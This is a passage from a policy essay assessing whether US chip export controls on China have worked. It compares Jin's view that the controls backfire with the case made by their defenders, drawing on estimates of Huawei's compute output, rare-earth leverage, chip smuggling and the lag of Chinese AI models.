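That would work only if the alternative policy slowed China down, and I doubt the low tariffs would do much. Chinese local officials would still compete to build technology companies because Beijing would still reward them for it. Low tariffs might keep some toy and furniture factories open longer, but they would not stop a city from backing a chipmaker.

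Selling advanced technology to China would probably have more effect, but it would hold back Chinese chipmakers rather than Chinese AI. If China could buy any Nvidia chip it wanted, Huawei would be weaker and Chinese AI developers would be stronger. Washington worries at least as much about China's AI as about its chips, so it would not get what it wants from a policy that held back Chinese chipmaking by supplying Chinese AI developers.

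The advice is also hard to reconcile with Jin's hope that the two countries will share technology. She told Fridman that American invention and Chinese mass production are "quite compatible", but a China that relies on American inventions is in much the same position as the stalled China described in her Financial Times article. A Chinese official could read that article as a reason to refuse American chips, and Beijing did discourage purchases of the H20 a few months later.

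Some American strategists had already proposed selling to China. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published an argument for keeping China dependent on American technology so that the US could deny access "when necessary". Jin's conditional advice is similar, but the CNAS author was recommending the policy in earnest. The idea has since lost support. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

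### The half-life of leverage

Jin would object that a threat like the one in the CNAS strategy works properly only once. "You use your leverage once, and that leverage has a half-life," she told Fridman. The next time it is "a lot less effective", because other countries and companies have started to find substitutes. She applied this to both China's rare earths and American technology. She also said that a country has power over another only while the two are deeply engaged, so America loses leverage by disengaging.

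If leverage decayed like a radioactive substance, losing half its strength every h years (its half-life), a fraction of 2^(−t/h) would remain after t years. With a half-life of two years, a quarter of the leverage that Washington used in October 2022 would remain in October 2026. With a half-life of ten years, about three quarters would remain. Jin doesn't estimate the half-life, but the policy depends on it. A government might be willing to use up leverage that lasts ten years if it thinks the next ten years will decide the AI contest.

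Rare earths offer a longer record than chips. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets for motors and weapons. In 2010, it cut off exports to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan then invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over roughly the next decade. But American and European manufacturers did little to reduce theirs, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and China was able to use export restrictions as leverage again 15 years later. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected each new round of Chinese mineral restrictions to do more damage than the last, rather than less, as a half-life would imply.

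China imposed two rounds of export controls on rare earths in 2025, in April and October. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, describes them as both retaliation and bargaining chips. The October rules provided for case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and Geopolitechs noted that the thresholds were almost identical to America's. Buyers have begun to prepare. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, and India's Tata Motors is diversifying its suppliers. Stockpiles protect buyers only temporarily, though, and a new refinery takes years to build.

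So leverage fades only when somebody pays for a substitute. Japan did so because it had been the target, while most others waited. This supports Jin's argument on chips, because China has been the target since 2019 and is spending heavily on substitutes. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported on research that reached a similar conclusion. But unlike rare earths, the best chips keep improving. Even if China can replace the American chips of 2022, it still lacks those of 2026, so the US regains some leverage each time Nvidia releases a better product.

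The Cold War suggests that export controls can stay effective for decades. From 1949 to 1994 America and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to find substitutes, and it copied Western computers and chips, but it never built a chip industry that could compete with the West's.

China is better placed to withstand export controls than the Soviet Union was. Jin told Fridman that the Soviet Union was technologically advanced but had far less civilian technology to sell. A Chinese chipmaker can pay for its research by selling to the world's largest electronics industry, while a Soviet one depended mostly on the state and the military. Nearly every country that made advanced technology also cooperated with CoCom, and the West gave up little trade by enforcing its controls. Countries that restrict exports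 to China lose more trade and find it harder to keep cooperating, so their controls will probably lose leverage faster than CoCom's did.

China is now preparing to restrict exports of its own technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or restricted. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that, by the ministry's count, 14 would be banned outright and 26 would need a licence. Twenty-three are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the bans would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and that the draft also lists design technology for AI chips with stacked components.

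Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. Associated Press' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) presents the revision as part of the technology race with the United States. Either way, Jin's warning applies to Beijing too. A foreign solar manufacturer that can no longer license Chinese technology has the same reason to develop its own that Huawei had in 2019.

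## The case for the controls and the evidence on Chinese chips and AI

Most defenders of the controls would agree with Jin that China is building up its own chip industry. They want to limit China's compute during the years they think will matter most for AI, and they may accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later in exchange. They can therefore concede much of what she says about Huawei and still think the controls are working.

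### Why supporters want to limit China's compute

Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argued in December 2025 that the American lead in AI rests on compute alone. McGuire worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He says that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else AI needs, but that the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018 and China cannot add chips that fast.

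He gave his military reasons in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He said AI could automate logistics, which would cancel one of America's traditional strengths, and could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Thousands of drones working together would also constantly send queries to an AI model, so an army would need a lot of compute to run the model as well as to train it. Chinese military procurement documents include requests for drone swarms and cyber tools and repeatedly mention DeepSeek, according to a Perry World House article. But some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips, according to the same article.

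CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls the controls a "strategic speed bump" and says they were meant to slow China, not stop it. If so, a Chinese company making an excellent AI chip in 2033 would not prove the policy wrong.

Supporters of the controls often quote Chinese executives. DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its v3.2 model. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent had made similar complaints. Executives who want to buy Nvidia chips have a reason to complain, but some of their companies have also turned customers away. Asia Society reported that Zhipu (also called Z.AI) cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. American developers are short of chips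 too, so China's shortage does not by itself show how much the controls have done.

### How much compute Huawei produces

The research group Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its supply of memory, the scarcest component. The researchers work out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory will support. For 2026 they arrive at about 1.5 million:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, which probably use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.
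- 430,000 older Ascend 910C chips, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in during 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more of the 950DT with smuggled HBM.

They then use calculating speed to convert both companies' chips into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces a little under 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

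McGuire worked from reported production plans instead, and Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Huawei's compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4–5% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Equal to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of US output |
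| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |

The last row probably understates what China can do alone, because it leaves out the 750,000 chips with slower memory that a Chinese manufacturer could supply. All of these figures compare the chips' rated specifications, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider for most work. But Huawei does somewhat better if one compares memory speed instead of calculating speed.

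Shortages of HBM and lithography machines keep the output low. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them this year. CXMT is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

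These estimates favour McGuire and Feith. Jin has said that Huawei came back stronger than ever, but it lost more ground in AI chips than her account suggests. According to McGuire, in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company produced no AI chips until 2024, and its best chip is now about four years behind Nvidia's. Jin could answer that Huawei's earlier position depended on a foreign manufacturer that Washington could cut off, and that SMIC's chips, though worse, are at least made by a Chinese company.

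### Success in chips or success in AI

Sales figures look much better for Jin. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell 44 percent to 678,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). That gave Huawei 28 percent of the market and Nvidia 34 percent. By July, Chinese chips' share had passed half, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

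This is the diverted demand that Jin describes, and several American analysts agree with her about its effect on Huawei. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the controls sped up Huawei's innovation because officials underestimated its state support and its ability to find substitutes. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes almost the same mechanism as Jin does.

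But IDC measures market share by the number of chips, and Huawei's Ascend 950 does about a seventh as many calculations as Nvidia's B300. A Chinese developer that replaces one Nvidia chip with one Huawei chip raises the domestic share but may well lose compute. The sales figures show that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers, but not that Chinese AI gained anything.

McGuire's analysis of the H200 makes the choice between the two aims fairly concrete. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, he calculated, China would get more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's measure the sale would be worth more than three times Huawei's entire output for the year. That puts a number on what Washington would give up by following Jin's conditional advice to sell China high technology. (China had received no H200s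 by April, according to Feith, who thought Beijing's own resistance might be part of the reason.)

### How Jin's 2022 forecasts turned out

Jin wrote in October 2022 that Chinese producers were expected to meet about 70 percent of the country's chip demand by 2025. That almost certainly did not happen, though the answer depends on whether the share includes every chip made in China, even in foreign-owned factories, or only chips from Chinese companies, and on whether it is measured by value or by number of chips. Jin did not say which she meant. The research firm IC Insights estimated that, by value, all production in China met about 17 percent of Chinese demand in 2021, and Chinese companies' production about 7 percent. It expected the broader figure to reach only about 21 percent by 2026.

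The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* recounts a February 2025 meeting with Xi Jinping in which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, still described self-sufficiency of more than 70 percent as a goal. China was also far from that level in AI chips. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million of them to China in the first half of 2025, roughly four times as many as Huawei.

Her more pessimistic forecast, that China might be ten years or more behind in advanced chips for consumer products, has also held up poorly. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation. McGuire says that Huawei now makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. But she was right to worry about cost. Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process is 40 to 50 percent more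 expensive than TSMC's, with about a third of the yield.

On AI chips, the evidence fits Jin's pessimism of 2022 better than her optimism of 2025. Her 2022 forecast that China's national effort was unlikely to catch "a fast-moving train" has held up best. Huawei's chips are improving, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by next year.

### Would China have moved as fast anyway?

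Feith denies that the controls drove China's successes in self-reliance. He points out that China came to dominate or replicate high-speed rail, solar power, batteries, shipbuilding and drones, though Washington never imposed comparable controls on any of them. CNAS, like Brands, says Beijing's ambition came before the controls.

Solar panels, batteries and drones are less useful examples for Feith because they were new fields, the kind in which Jin herself expects Chinese industrial policy to work. High-speed rail is a better example, because foreign companies led at first and China caught up without an embargo. Chips had the same state support for many years, but China did not catch up in the same way, at least not until the controls. The evidence supports Jin on the ordinary business decisions of Chinese factories and data centres.

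McGuire would say that chips are different because of the machines needed to make them. He calls chips the hardest thing on earth for China to make for itself, since the equipment it lacks is the most complicated that people have ever built. This is compatible with Jin's argument, because the ban on chips and the ban on equipment have opposing effects, and no study has measured their net effect.

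Beijing's policy makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the controls. Perry World House reports that officials have told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and Chinese factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Meanwhile, officials were considering letting companies import H200s for advanced AI research. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats China's national effort to make its own chips as a bigger problem for the controls than smuggling, and predicts that China will keep innovating over the longer term.

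Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, reaches a conclusion close to Jin's in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that the controls have spread from a narrow set of security technologies to large parts of the chip industry. According to Asia Society, whose website also carries an article attacking his position, he would lift all controls on memory chips and restrict only the most advanced technology. McGuire would least like to lose the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because memory supply now limits how many chips Huawei can finish. If Epoch AI's model is right, Triolo's proposal would raise Chinese compute faster than almost any other change in the rules.

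### How long the advantage has to last

Jin considers the effects of the controls over decades, and her favourite comparison is Napoleon's blockade, while the defenders mostly consider a timescale of years. Perry World House calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time".

Epoch AI's forecast suggests that the delay is real until 2030, when the forecast ends. As CXMT expands, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over what Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers should shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's chips should go from delivering 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's to 9 times as much, which would keep Huawei far behind. Even if China expanded its memory production much faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028. Huawei announced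 a faster roadmap in September, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expected it to be about four years behind until 2030.

The forecast is much less certain after that. Huawei plans to start stacking logic circuits vertically in its AI chips in 2030, and Chinese lithography machines might follow. A chip industry that the controls helped to build could then be a serious competitor, as Jin warns.

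Whether that matters depends on how AI develops in the meantime. Rhodium Group says the American debate centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If it works, a lead of a year or two could become much larger, and four years of delay would matter a great deal. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, disagrees in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He sees no finish line in AI, expects competitors to copy every advance, and thinks the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely. He concedes that some controls could gain time if the two countries went to war.

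Evidence about Huawei's chips is not enough to decide whether the controls are justified. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 could accept all of Jin's claims about Chinese chipmaking and still support the controls.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one's ability. Graylin says that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, put the American lead at three to six months before the latest restrictions and growing to nine. Both put the gap before November 2026 at months rather than years, but neither explains how he measured it, and the result depends a good deal on which tests and models one compares.

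That is surprisingly small given the gap in chips. Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's. If American developers' largest training runs were also 25 times the size of Chinese ones, Chinese developers would be about 2.2 years behind in scale, since training runs grow 4.2-fold a year (4.2^2.2 is roughly 25). The comparison is rough because no developer uses a whole year's chips for one model. Still, Chinese developers must have been getting a lot from somewhere other than Huawei.

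Better algorithms are one possible source, which would count as evidence for Jin's idea of crisis innovation, and American chips are another. Feith cited an independent analysis that estimated smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and three quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

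Nanos and colleagues estimate 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would imply even more, and they cite public trade statistics. China records imports of Taiwanese-made servers worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending there, because China lists where a product was made and Taiwan lists where it went next. Some difference is normal, and the category includes unrestricted servers, but the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

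None of this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models in data centres in third countries, according to Perry World House. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu has since trained a model on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* still predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

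Even the Chinese chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic circuits from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million such circuits for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Some of the recovery that impressed Jin in 2025 therefore depended on Taiwanese manufacturing.

The small gap between models up to the autumn of 2026 therefore supports neither side. Jin can say that China kept up despite the controls, and McGuire can say that it kept up because Washington did not enforce them.

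### What has changed since November 2026

The restrictions on rented compute that took effect in November have begun to test these explanations. American developers have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not done so, partly because of new defences against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The loss of compute could delay the model into 2027. Its rival Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also announced a delay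 to its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. In the Chinese state press, Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) cites a report by the American broadcaster CNBC that the gap between the best models could widen through 2027.

These early signs support the case for the controls because they suggest that Chinese developers did depend on American compute. But most are forecasts or remarks by unnamed insiders, and Z.AI's delay began with distillation, which is unrelated to chips.

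The mechanisms Jin describes may also be at work. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets it match models about three times as large. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own chips.
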